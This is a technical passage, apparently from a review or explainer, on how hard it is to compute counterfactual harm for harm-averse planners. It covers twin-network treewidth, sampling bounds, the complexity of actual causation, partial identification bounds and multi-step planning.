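The twin network has more variables and connections than the original, but Han and colleagues prove that its treewidth is at most $2w+1$. They take the best order for removing variables from the original network and remove each copy immediately after its original. Every table then contains at most the variables of the corresponding original table and their copies, so a table of $w+1$ variables grows to at most $2(w+1)$. The computation needed for a counterfactual query is therefore at most about the square of that needed for an ordinary one.

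With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the largest table grows from $2^{11}$ entries, or 2,048, to at most $2^{22}$, or about 4 million. A laptop can handle either. With a treewidth of 30, the largest table could grow from 2 billion entries to more than $10^{18}$, so a counterfactual query could be infeasible on a model where ordinary queries are demanding but feasible. Some networks reach the bound, but the half adder has a treewidth of 3 and its twin network has a treewidth of 4, while the bound allows 7.

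Han and colleagues extend the bound to $N$ worlds, for which the treewidth is at most $N(w+1)-1$. A planner that uses the harm-penalised utility rarely needs more than two worlds at once, because it compares each action with the default separately. Ten candidate actions therefore require ten two-world computations rather than one eleven-world computation. A definition of harm that compares an action with the best alternative for each patient can require more worlds at once. With two treatments and the option of no treatment, it involves three worlds and, for a causal model of treewidth 10, tables of up to $2^{33}$ (about 8.6 billion) entries.

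Causal treewidth, a refinement of treewidth, often gives a lower estimate of the computation needed. Exact algorithms can arrange the variables in groups and pass tables between them, and a table normally includes every variable that both sides need. In a structural causal model, every variable except the noise is a function of its causes, so each side can keep its own copy of the function and recompute the value. The table can then often leave the variable out. This works whatever the function is. Causal treewidth is never larger than treewidth, and it can stay small in families of networks whose treewidth grows without limit. The bound of $2w+1$ also applies to causal treewidth.

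Han and colleagues also tested random networks with 50 to 300 variables and at most three, five or seven direct causes per variable, generating 50 networks for each combination. The twin's width was always less than twice the original's, and often much less. The twins were wider when every caused variable had its own noise variable, as in a typical structural causal model, because the two worlds then share more information. These widths come from heuristics, since finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, and random diagrams may not resemble models of medicine or driving. Still, the tests suggest that the squared cost overstates the computation needed for typical networks.

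Researchers have separately proved hardness results for "counterfactual explanations", meaning the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's output, such as the extra income that would get a loan approved. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey this work in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and note that all of it leaves out causal mechanisms. The hardness results therefore don't apply to the harm calculation.

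### Estimating expected harm by sampling

A planner that only needs the expected harm of an action before taking it can often avoid abduction altogether. Suppose it knows the context $x$, and nothing unobserved influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose also that the context carries no information about the noise in the outcome's equation, as in the models of Richens and colleagues, where all the noise variables are independent. Write $e$ for that noise and $Y_a(e)$ for the outcome it produces under action $a$. For outcomes one can list, expected harm is

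$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]&=\sum_{y,\,y^*}P(y\mid a,x)\,P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\,U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\\&=\sum_{y,\,y^*}P(Y_a=y,\,Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid x)\,\max\{0,\,U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}\\&=\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\max\{0,\,U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a}(e))-U(a,x,Y_a(e))\}\big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line combines the earlier formulas for harm and expected harm. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the joint probability of the real and imagined outcomes, so the conditioning on $y$ disappears. Because there is no hidden confounding, we can also drop the conditioning on $a$, which gives the second line. The third line holds because the noise determines both outcomes.

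The planner can therefore draw the noise from its known distribution many times. For each draw, it runs the equations once with the action and once with the default and records any shortfall, then it averages the results. For treatment 2, a draw of "robust and allergic" gives a patient who lives untreated and dies on the drug, which is a shortfall of 1. About 10% of draws give this result, and the rest give zero.

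Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number of draws. If harm lies between 0 and 1, the estimate will be within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

draws. An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws, or 36,890 runs of the model. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. A larger model makes each run slower, but it doesn't increase the number of runs, and treewidth has no effect. The planner can also use the same draws for many actions. For all of 100 actions to be within 0.01 at once, with 95% confidence, 41,471 draws are enough.

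Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws, about 1.8 million. Harm aversion also increases the number of draws needed, because the harm-penalised utility multiplies any error in the harm by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=100$, as in the aripiprazole calculation, keeping the error in the penalty within 0.01 means estimating harm to within 0.0001, which takes about 184 million draws under this formula. Even an estimate with a small additive error can miss a rare harm completely.

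Sampling doesn't contradict the earlier hardness results. In the example where a formula determines who dies, 18,445 draws would estimate the harm rate to within one percentage point, but they couldn't establish that the rate is exactly zero, which is as hard as satisfiability.

### When evidence reveals something about the noise

Abduction is needed again when the agent has evidence that depends on the noise in the outcome's equation. Suppose a blood test is positive for 90% of patients who are allergic to treatment 2 and for 10% of the others. A positive result raises the probability of an allergy from 20% to 69%. Since half of allergic patients would have recovered untreated, the expected harm of treatment 2 rises from 0.1 to about 0.35. The planner now has to draw the noise from its distribution among patients who test positive.

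The simplest way to do so is rejection sampling, which draws noise as before and discards every draw that contradicts the evidence. Here 26% of patients test positive, so the planner needs about 71,000 draws on average to keep 18,445. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence, and detailed evidence is improbable, so the method takes longer the more a doctor knows about a patient. If a patient's file contains 20 independent yes-or-no findings, each as likely as not, only about one draw in a million matches, and the planner needs around 19 billion draws.

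Better methods exist for many models, but no method is fast for all of them unless P = NP. As Kwisthout recounts, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 when there is evidence, even if there is only one piece of it and each variable has at most three arrows into it. A guarantee of 1/2 is useless, since always guessing 0.5 achieves it. They also ruled out fast randomised algorithms, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

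A similar construction shows that expected harm is hard even to approximate. Half of patients have a hidden trait, and a drug kills exactly those patients, all of whom would have lived untreated. Each patient's noise also includes $n+10$ coin flips, the first $n$ of which set the variables of a formula. A test is positive if the patient has the trait and the first $n$ coins satisfy the formula, or if the patient lacks the trait and all $n+10$ coins land heads. If no setting of the variables satisfies the formula, every patient who tests positive lacks the trait, and the expected harm of treating them is zero. If even one setting satisfies it, a patient who tests positive has the trait with probability above 0.999. Estimating the expected harm after a positive test with an error below about one half would therefore solve satisfiability.

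In 1997 Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomised method for networks with little evidence and no extreme probabilities. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of determinism, and the equations of a structural causal model are deterministic. For an ordinary question, a modeller can avoid probabilities of zero and one by folding the noise into the probability tables. But a twin network needs the noise as explicit variables, because they connect the actual and counterfactual worlds. Causal treewidth helps here because it takes advantage of determinism.

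Programs that solve satisfiability problems can also be used to estimate harm. They take exponential time in the worst case but are often fast in practice. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) studied which approximations become easy for an algorithm that can call such a solver. They argue that the only standard approximation that becomes easy is an estimate with a bounded relative error and a small chance of failure. This is enough to estimate the rate of harm given evidence, which is the probability of harm and evidence together divided by the probability of the evidence. If both probabilities are estimated within a factor of 1.05, their ratio is within a factor of about 1.10, however improbable the evidence is.

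Assessing harm after the event also requires abduction, because the outcome is then evidence. To judge whether treatment 2 harmed a patient who died, an investigator must use only the noise draws that lead to death on treatment 2, which rules out four in five. For a very rare outcome, investigating one case can take far more computation than estimating the expected harm did beforehand.

### The cost of searching for actual causes

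If the noise is fully known, so that nothing about the patient is uncertain, the formula of Richens and colleagues takes only two runs of the model. The definition of Beckers and colleagues is still hard to evaluate, because it requires searching over sets of variables to hold fixed.

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in a class called DP. A problem is in DP if a "yes" requires two conditions, one that is quick to prove when true and one that is quick to refute when false. An example is deciding whether the largest group of mutual friends in a social network has exactly 50 members. Listing 50 mutual friends proves that a group of that size exists, and listing 51 would refute the claim that none is larger.

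Harm has the same two-part structure. To prove the first part, one names an alternative action and the variables to hold fixed, then runs the model. To refute the second part, which keeps irrelevant details out of the cause, one names a smaller part of the action that would have been enough. If the action sets only one variable, the second part holds automatically and the problem is in NP.

Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an action harms someone is at least as hard as any problem in DP. They start from Halpern's 2015 proof that deciding actual causation is DP-complete. Given any question about whether an action caused an event, they add an outcome worth 0 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, and set the default utility to 1. The action then harms someone exactly when it caused the event, so any fast test for harm could also be used to decide causation quickly.

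They say that computing the amount of harm is complete for the class $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$. This class contains the quantities that a fast algorithm can compute if it can also query an imaginary device that instantly solves any problem in NP, with the number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Their algorithm lists the possible amounts of harm and repeatedly halves the list, using each query to check whether the harm is at least some value. With 1,000 possible amounts, it needs about ten queries.

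For the other direction, they encode the problem of finding the largest number of variables that can be true in a satisfying assignment. The actual action sets every variable to false and produces an outcome worth −1. An alternative that satisfies the formula produces an outcome worth the number of variables it makes true. The harm is one more than this largest number. This argument seems to overlook the rule against irrelevant details, which would exclude any variable that could have stayed false. The exact classification is therefore less certain than the DP result. Computing the amount of harm is NP-hard in any case, because a positive amount means the action did harm.

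Earlier definitions of actual causation were even harder to compute. Halpern and Pearl's original definition allowed other variables to take values they didn't actually have, then required a check that this hadn't created a false dependence. In one example, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. If A loads the first gun but only C shoots, the original definition wrongly counts A's loading as a cause of the death. The updated definition corrected this with a more extensive check.

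| Definition | Values at which other variables may be held | Difficulty of deciding causation |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any, with a check | NP-complete if all variables are two-valued, otherwise $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Updated (2005) | Any, with a more extensive check | $D_2^P$-complete |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | DP-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the original definition in 2002. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved the result for the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class of problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response, and $D_2^P$ is related to it as DP is to NP. The extra difficulty comes from checking a proposed set of values against all its subsets. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues found that the complexity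 under the updated definition drops to $\Sigma_2^P$ if the cause is a single variable. The modified definition, which Beckers and colleagues use, doesn't need this check because it holds variables only at their actual values.

Richens and colleagues cite the DP result as a practical objection to the causal account. They say the search limits the account to models with a few simple variables. They point out that even their own dose-response model, which is tiny compared with a real clinical decision, has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, and that most applications of machine learning involve too many possibilities to list.

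Beckers and colleagues expect complexity to be a minor obstacle. They argue that in many cases of interest the model has few variables with few values, so exhaustive search is feasible. In large policy decisions, many people are alike in the relevant respects, and an algorithm could exploit that symmetry. They also say that a but-for test, which holds nothing fixed, is often enough, and the computation it requires grows only with the number of alternative actions.

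The dose-response model is a weak example for the objection because it has only one action and one outcome. There are no intermediate variables to hold fixed, and a planner could compare 301 doses between 0 and 30 mg in steps of 0.1 mg. The objection is stronger for models with many intermediate variables. With 10 of them, there are 1,024 sets of variables to try holding fixed, so 18,445 noise draws take about 19 million runs for each alternative action, which is feasible if the model is simple. With 30, they take about 20 trillion runs.

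The but-for test takes little compute, but unlike the causal account, it doesn't count a death as harm from the treatment if the disease would have killed the patient anyway. It finds that both treatments harm 16% of patients, because it misses the further 4% whom treatment 2 killed before the disease could.

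## How hard is it when the causal model is only partly known?

Most planners have only a partly specified model. A hospital has trial results, patient records and some idea of which variables affect which, and many noise distributions may fit all of that equally well. The data determine how wide the range of possible harm is, and the time needed to compute its upper and lower bounds depends on the model's size and structure.

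### What a trial reveals about harm

Even unlimited data can fail to determine the harm rate, as in the hospital's perfect trial, because nobody experiences both options. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out exactly how much we can learn from such data.

The limits on harm follow from simple arithmetic. Let $p_0$ be the share of people who would do well under the default action, $p_1$ the share who would do well under the proposed action, and $h$ the harm rate. A trial measures $p_0$ and $p_1$. Once $h$ has a value, subtraction gives the other three shares:

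| | Well under the action | Badly under the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well under the default | $p_0-h$ | $h$ | $p_0$ |
| Badly under the default | $p_1-p_0+h$ | $1-p_1-h$ | $1-p_0$ |
| Total | $p_1$ | $1-p_1$ | $1$ |

None of these shares can be negative, so

$$\max\{0,\;p_0-p_1\}\;\le\;h\;\le\;\min\{p_0,\;1-p_1\}$$

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. They are sharp, meaning the data can't exclude any value between them, because every such $h$ gives a possible table with the right totals. For treatment 2, $p_0=0.5$ and $p_1=0.8$, so the harm rate lies between zero and 20%, as before.

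Knowing something about each patient can narrow the range. Suppose a blood marker divides patients into two equal groups, and the trial reports survival for each group.

| Group | Survive untreated | Survive on treatment 2 | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Marker absent | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 5% | 15% |

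The last row averages the bounds of the two groups. Kallus proves that this average is sharp for the whole population. If $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ are the shares of group $x$ who do well under the default and under the action, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)\}\big]\;\le\;h\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu_0(x),\,1-\mu_1(x)\}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over groups in proportion to their size.

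The lower bound depends only on average treatment effects. A group that the action helps on average adds zero, and a group that it hurts on average adds the size of its loss. Here half of patients lose 10 percentage points of survival, so the lower bound is 5%. This explains Sarvet and Stensrud's finding that counterfactual analysis and comparisons of average outcomes detect harm in the same cases.

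It also limits what a hospital can learn about whether its own policy harms patients. Suppose the hospital gives each group the option with the better average outcome, so it treats only patients without the marker. Kallus proves that under such a policy, the lower bound on the share of people who would have done better with the other option is always zero. The hospital can therefore never prove from the data that its policy harms anyone, though it usually can't rule out harm either. In this example, the upper bound is 10%.

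Within a group, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the harm rate equals the smallest of four probabilities, those of a good and a bad outcome under each of the two actions. The gap is therefore zero only if the outcome is certain under at least one action. Kallus's identifiability theorem follows from this. It states that a trial determines the harm rate exactly only if the gap is zero in practically every group where the two policies differ. A test that picks out every patient who would recover untreated would meet this condition, but almost nothing that doctors measure does.

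Graded outcomes follow the same pattern. Suppose 30% of treated patients have a quality-of-life score below 5, while 20% of untreated patients score 5 or lower. Treatment must then have lowered the score of at least 10% of patients. The general lower bound uses whichever threshold makes this gap largest in each group.

### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied the bounds to a large French experiment on help for unemployed people. The experiment compared standard benefits, counselling by a public agency and counselling by private firms, and measured whether people found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the average re-employment rate, so a government might make the change, especially if it also saved money.

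When Kallus ignored personal characteristics, the lower bound on harm was zero for this change and for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Including characteristics recorded before the experiment raised all three lower bounds above zero, and the lower ends of their confidence intervals were above zero too. Each change would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. The characteristics predicted outcomes rather poorly, so the ranges narrowed only somewhat. Kallus can't tell from this analysis which people would be harmed, but suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative. A government could keep offering those groups the old programme.

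Estimating the bounds means judging from limited data which groups lose, and some of those judgements will be wrong. A mistake reduces the lower bound, because it either leaves out a group that lost or includes one that gained. Kallus's estimator preserves this property in large samples if the probabilities of assignment are known, as they are in a trial. Misjudging the groups then widens the range but doesn't make it exclude the true value.

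Researchers can observe both outcomes with software because they can rerun it on the same input with one thing changed. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time. Such experiments can settle questions that passive data can't, however much of it there is, but choosing them also takes computation. Deciding whether any experiment within a given resource limit can distinguish two candidate models is NP-complete, even if no variable has more than two direct causes.

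### Listing every possible response

The table used to derive the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds divides people into four types: those who do well either way, those who do badly either way, those the action helps and those it harms. A yes-or-no outcome can respond to a yes-or-no action in only these four ways. A canonical model extends this idea to a whole causal diagram. It gives each variable's noise one value for every possible response function, which is a rule that assigns the variable a value for each combination of values of its direct causes.

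The number of response functions grows very quickly. A variable with $k$ yes-or-no causes has $2^k$ combinations of inputs, and a yes-or-no variable can take either value for each of them, which gives

$$2^{2^k}$$

response functions. Two causes give 16, three give 256 and four give 65,536. Five give about 4.3 billion.

Replacing the real noise with this list loses nothing. A patient's noise may include thousands of genes and habits, but two patients with the same response function have the same outcome in every actual or imagined situation, so only the total probability of each response function matters. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves that this works for every causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. If a hidden cause affects several variables, it needs one value for each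 combination of their response functions. Balke and Pearl used the idea in the 1990s for trials in which some patients ignore their assignment. In these trials, a hidden trait affects both whether patients take the drug and whether they recover. Treatment can respond to assignment in four ways, and recovery to treatment in four, so the trait needs 16 values.

A planner that knows something about the mechanism can remove response functions from the list. For example, the account of how treatment 1 works rules out the harmed type. In *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) note that keeping the full list probably makes a model too cautious. They also warn that the equations and the data must be compatible, and give a case in which a published bound misses the true value.

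### Linear programs

Once the response functions are listed, finding the range of harm is an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the probabilities of the response functions, which the data constrain, and the planner looks for the smallest and largest harm consistent with the data.

Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical figures for men show how this works. Write $q_{x,ab}$ for the share of men with choice $x$ (1 for treatment), outcome $a$ if untreated and outcome $b$ if treated. There are eight such shares. The records give the share of men with each combination of choice and outcome, and so four equations:

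$$\begin{aligned}q_{0,00}+q_{0,01}&=0.09, & q_{0,10}+q_{0,11}&=0.21,\\ q_{1,00}+q_{1,10}&=0.21, & q_{1,01}+q_{1,11}&=0.49\end{aligned}$$

The harm rate is $q_{0,10}+q_{1,10}$. From the records alone it could be anything from zero to 42%. From the trial alone, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give zero to 21%. The trial's recovery rates, 49% with treatment and 21% without, add two equations to the four above:

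$$\begin{aligned}q_{0,01}+q_{0,11}+q_{1,01}+q_{1,11}&=0.49\\ q_{0,10}+q_{0,11}+q_{1,10}+q_{1,11}&=0.21\end{aligned}$$

Men who choose treatment and recover account for the whole 0.49 in the first equation, so $q_{0,01}$ and $q_{0,11}$ are zero. That makes $q_{0,10}$ equal to 0.21, which is the whole total in the second equation, so $q_{1,10}=0$. The harm rate is therefore exactly 21%, although either source alone would leave a wide range of possible rates.

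This is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum under restrictions that are also weighted sums. Fast methods exist for linear programs, and the solution is the exact end of the range. Balke and Pearl used one in 1997 to bound the effects of actions. But Zaffalon and colleagues point out that the program grows exponentially with the size of the model, so in practice the method is feasible only for very small models.

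### When the unknowns multiply

Many models don't give a linear program. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works through an abstract example that can be read medically. A drug affects survival only through blood pressure. A hidden trait influences both whether patients take the drug and whether their pressure is under control, while survival has separate noise. Half of patients take the drug. Pressure is under control in 70% of those who take it and 50% of those who don't. Of patients with controlled pressure, 60% survive, compared with 40% of the rest.

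The drug's average effect on survival is the answer to a linear program, and it lies between a loss of 8 percentage points and a gain of 12. The harm rate is more complicated, because the drug can harm a patient in two ways. It can bring pressure under control in someone who would survive only without that control, or it can disturb the pressure of someone who would survive only with it. Let $s$ and $t$ be the shares of patients whose pressure the drug brings under control and disturbs. Let $b$ and $a$ be the shares who would survive only with uncontrolled pressure and only with controlled pressure. Then

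$$h=s\,b+t\,a$$

The formula multiplies four shares, all of them unknown. The data determine survival at each level of blood pressure, which is enough to calculate an ordinary effect, but harm depends on how the same patient would fare at two different levels, which the data don't determine. This example is small enough to solve by hand, and the harm rate can be anything from zero to 48%.

In general, the planner has to solve a polynomial program, in which unknowns can be multiplied together. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a program gives the exact range for any counterfactual question on any causal diagram with finitely many observed values. Guilherme Duarte and colleagues also reduced the problem to polynomial programming. Solving a polynomial program can take exponential time. Even with three yes-or-no variables and two overlapping hidden causes, each hidden cause can need 32 values,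 and the program multiplies the two causes' probabilities.

Bellot found an exact test for when a single linear program is enough. It applies to diagrams in which each group of variables connected by hidden causes has at most two such causes. Some questions with the same form as harm meet its condition. For example, if blood pressure and survival also share a hidden cause, one joint distribution describes how both respond, and the products disappear. In Bellot's example of this kind, the share of people who do well only if treated is between zero and 60%. Assuming that treatment never lowers the intermediate variable reduces the upper bound to 45% and keeps the program linear.

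Other cases are also easy. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) covers judgements made after the event, when the values of all the model's observed variables have been recorded. If the action affects the outcome through a single chain of variables, an investigator can work backwards from the outcome, solving a small optimisation problem at each link. In *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) use no causal diagram, only the ordering of variables that the question implies. Their linear program gives tight bounds for any counterfactual question, but dropping the diagram's assumptions can only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

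Partly specified causal models can be hard to compute with even when their diagrams are simple. In a polytree, at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. When the model is fully specified, exact inference on a polytree is fast as long as no variable has many direct causes. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that with a partly specified model, even calculating an action's effect on one variable is NP-hard on polytrees. The data only narrow each noise distribution to a set of possibilities, so finding an end of the range of possible answers means choosing the right extreme distribution from every set at once. With 30 noise variables and two extreme distributions for each, there are about a billion combinations.

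Bounding harm is at least as hard as bounding an ordinary causal effect, because when the default action guarantees everyone the best outcome, the harm rate of any other action is its probability of a worse one. Zaffalon and colleagues address this difficulty with an approximate method, causal expectation-maximisation, that searches for models compatible with the data.

### Whether any model fits

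Complexity theorists have studied a more general problem called satisfiability in the causal hierarchy, which is to decide whether any structural causal model makes every statement in a given list of probability statements true. Suppose the statements are that 50% of patients survive untreated, that 80% survive on treatment 2, and that at least 25% would survive untreated but die on treatment 2. No model fits, because the harm rate can't exceed the 20% who die on treatment 2. If the last figure were 15%, some model would fit. A method that answers such questions could also find the highest possible harm rate by repeatedly halving the interval containing it. Seven questions would locate it to within one percentage point.

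The hierarchy, named after Judea Pearl, has three levels. Probabilistic statements describe what happens when nobody intervenes. Interventional statements describe what would happen under an action. Counterfactual statements can combine outcomes of the same case under different actions, as any statement about the harm rate does. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) completed a classification of how hard satisfiability is at each level. Each version of the problem in the table is complete for the class named.

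| Statements allowed | Probabilistic | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NP | NP | NP |
| Polynomial | $\exists\mathbb{R}$ | $\exists\mathbb{R}$ | $\exists\mathbb{R}$ |
| Linear, with summation | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Polynomial, with summation | succ-$\exists\mathbb{R}$ | succ-$\exists\mathbb{R}$ | succ-$\exists\mathbb{R}$ |

Linear statements compare weighted sums of probabilities, and polynomial statements can also multiply them. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class succ-$\exists\mathbb{R}$ is its counterpart for systems that are exponentially long but have a short description.

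Without summation, counterfactual statements are no harder than probabilistic ones, because a short piece of evidence is enough at every level. If any model fits a list of linear statements, so does one that gives positive probability to only about as many noise values as there are statements. For each of those values, the evidence only has to describe what happens under the actions the list mentions. A list of 100 statements mentions few actions, so the description is short and quick to check.

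Summation is the usual shorthand for adding up probabilities over all values of some variables. Writing out a sum over 20 yes-or-no variables takes about a million terms, while the shorthand fits on one line. Since complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, shortening the input makes the problem harder, and by a different amount at each level:

- $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ is the class NP with one addition, which is that the method checking the evidence can instantly find out whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Probabilistic statements need this because a sum can count satisfying assignments.
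- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. With interventions, a short sum can require a statement to hold for every setting of some variables while others respond. A program can check these settings one at a time without storing the whole model.
- NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Counterfactual statements compare different interventions on the same case, so the program needs the whole model at once, and the model can be exponentially large.

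Researchers believe that each of these three classes is harder than the last, but nobody has proved this for every step. NEXP-complete problems, at the top level, provably have no general polynomial-time method, even if P = NP. This follows from a standard theorem that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

### Restrictions that make satisfiability tractable

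Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, looked for features of the input that limit the exponential part of the running time. For linear probabilistic statements, the problem reduces to a linear program of manageable size if two features are small: the number of values each variable can take, and the treewidth of a graph that connects variables appearing in the same probability term.

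This fails as soon as the statements mention interventions. Even if all variables are binary and the graph consists of separate pairs, satisfiability for linear interventional statements is NP-complete. The proof uses pairs of variables $A$ and $B$, and states that forcing $A$ to be true makes $B$ false and that forcing $B$ to be true makes $A$ false. Whichever variable comes first in the causal order isn't affected by the other, so it must always be false. Choosing the order therefore works like choosing true or false for a variable in a logical formula, and further statements can encode the formula.

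For linear counterfactual statements, Ganian and colleagues found an algorithm that is efficient, in the technical sense, when both the number of variables and the number of values per variable are small. It tries every causal order and solves a linear program for each, with one unknown for every combination of response functions. For $n$ yes-or-no variables, each program has $2^{2^n-1}$ unknowns, which is 128 for three variables and 32,768 for four. Five variables need about 2.1 billion unknowns for each of 120 orders, so the method is practical only for tiny models. The researchers also show that, under standard assumptions, dropping either restriction removes the efficiency guarantee.

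The guarantee doesn't extend to polynomial statements, which remain $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete even with a single variable. This matters for causal diagrams because stating that two noise variables are independent requires multiplying their probabilities. Summation is allowed only if the depth of nested sums has a fixed limit.

A planner assessing one action usually has a much easier problem than these classifications suggest. It normally knows that treatment comes before recovery, so the proof that relies on an unknown causal order doesn't apply. It also compares only two actions, while the formulas behind the NEXP result involve exponentially many. With a yes-or-no outcome and a good trial, it can leave out the intermediate variables and use the Fréchet–Hoeffding formula, however complicated the drug's route through the body is. Leaving them out may widen the range of possible harm rates,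 but the range still includes the true rate.

The polytree result is more relevant because it concerns a single question about a known diagram with known equations. It applies to a planner that tries to compute the narrowest range its detailed model and data support.

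## What does planning over many steps add to the cost?

A doctor treating a patient usually makes a series of decisions, sometimes dozens, and each one changes what the next can achieve. An injury may also appear long after the action that caused it. A harm-averse planner therefore has to compare whole courses of events, and planning over many steps can take a lot of computation even without harm aversion.

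### The cost of ordinary planning

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At every step, the world is in one of several states. The agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

A planner finds the best policy by working backwards from the end, a method called dynamic programming. It computes the best action in each state when one step remains, uses those results to compute the best action when two steps remain, and so on. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, this takes roughly $n^2mT$ operations. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is 200 million operations, or less than a second of computing.

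Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that an agent that can see the state can find the best plan in polynomial time. If the agent has only partial information, as a doctor does, and plans for a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and the number of possible observation histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

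Planning is also hard when a list of facts describes the state, because 30 yes-or-no facts already give about a billion states. Deciding whether any plan reaches a goal in such a problem is PSPACE-complete even without randomness. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) found that one kind of counterfactual question is often no harder to answer. The question is what smallest change to a planning problem would allow a plan with some desired property. In their example, a delivery driver cannot reach a truck parked at the depot, and the answer is to start the driver at the depot. Assessing harm instead requires comparing two courses of events in the same problem.

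### Two worlds at once

Suppose we judge harm over a whole episode, by comparing a person's total utility with the total that a default policy would have given them. A Markov decision process supplies only probabilities, so we first rewrite it as a structural causal model in which noise $U_t$ determines each move. The default world, marked with a bar, starts in the same state and receives the same noise:

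$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t,A_t,U_t),\qquad \bar S_{t+1}=f(\bar S_t,\bar A_t,U_t)$$

If $R$ is the person's utility at each step, the harm of the episode is

$$h=\max\Big\{0,\;\sum_t R(\bar S_t,\bar A_t)-\sum_t R(S_t,A_t)\Big\}$$

The maximum makes this computationally demanding. A planner can add up ordinary rewards one step at a time, which is why dynamic programming works for them. But whether a person has lost out overall isn't settled until the end, so the planner has to track both worlds and the running difference between their totals. With 1,000 states, there are a million pairs of states. If each step is worth a whole number from 0 to 10, the difference over 20 steps can be any whole number from −200 to 200, so there are up to 401 million combinations. Dynamic programming over all of them takes up to $8\times10^{16}$ operations, or about two and a half years at a billion a second.

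That is still polynomial in the number of states, and many models need much less. Most pairs may never occur, and once the two worlds reach the same state and follow the same policy, they stay together. If utility depends only on the final state, as with life and death, the planner can drop the running difference. But if each step's utility is an arbitrary decimal, almost every history may produce its own difference, so the planner has to round.

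Estimating the harm of a given policy is far easier than finding the best policy. Sampling works as it does for a single action. If harm lies between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 requires 18,445 draws, which take about 740,000 simulated steps for a 20-step episode.

Finding the best policy is also harder because the agent sees only the actual world. It has to act on probabilities for the state of the default world, so the paired problem is partially observed even if the original one was not. Dynamic programming over pairs therefore no longer solves it directly, although the problem is a restricted case because the agent's actions can't affect the default world. If every move reveals its noise exactly, this difficulty disappears because the agent can work out the state of the default world as it goes along.

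All this assumes that the planner knows $f$. If it knows only the transition probabilities, the noise needs one value for each response function from states and actions to next states. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $n^{nm}$ such functions, or $10^{40}$ for 10 states and 4 actions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) replaces the search over these values with exact formulas for the range of each counterfactual probability. The formulas rely on two assumptions about how the worlds resemble each other. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to transition probabilities estimated from data.

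### Which other actions would have helped?

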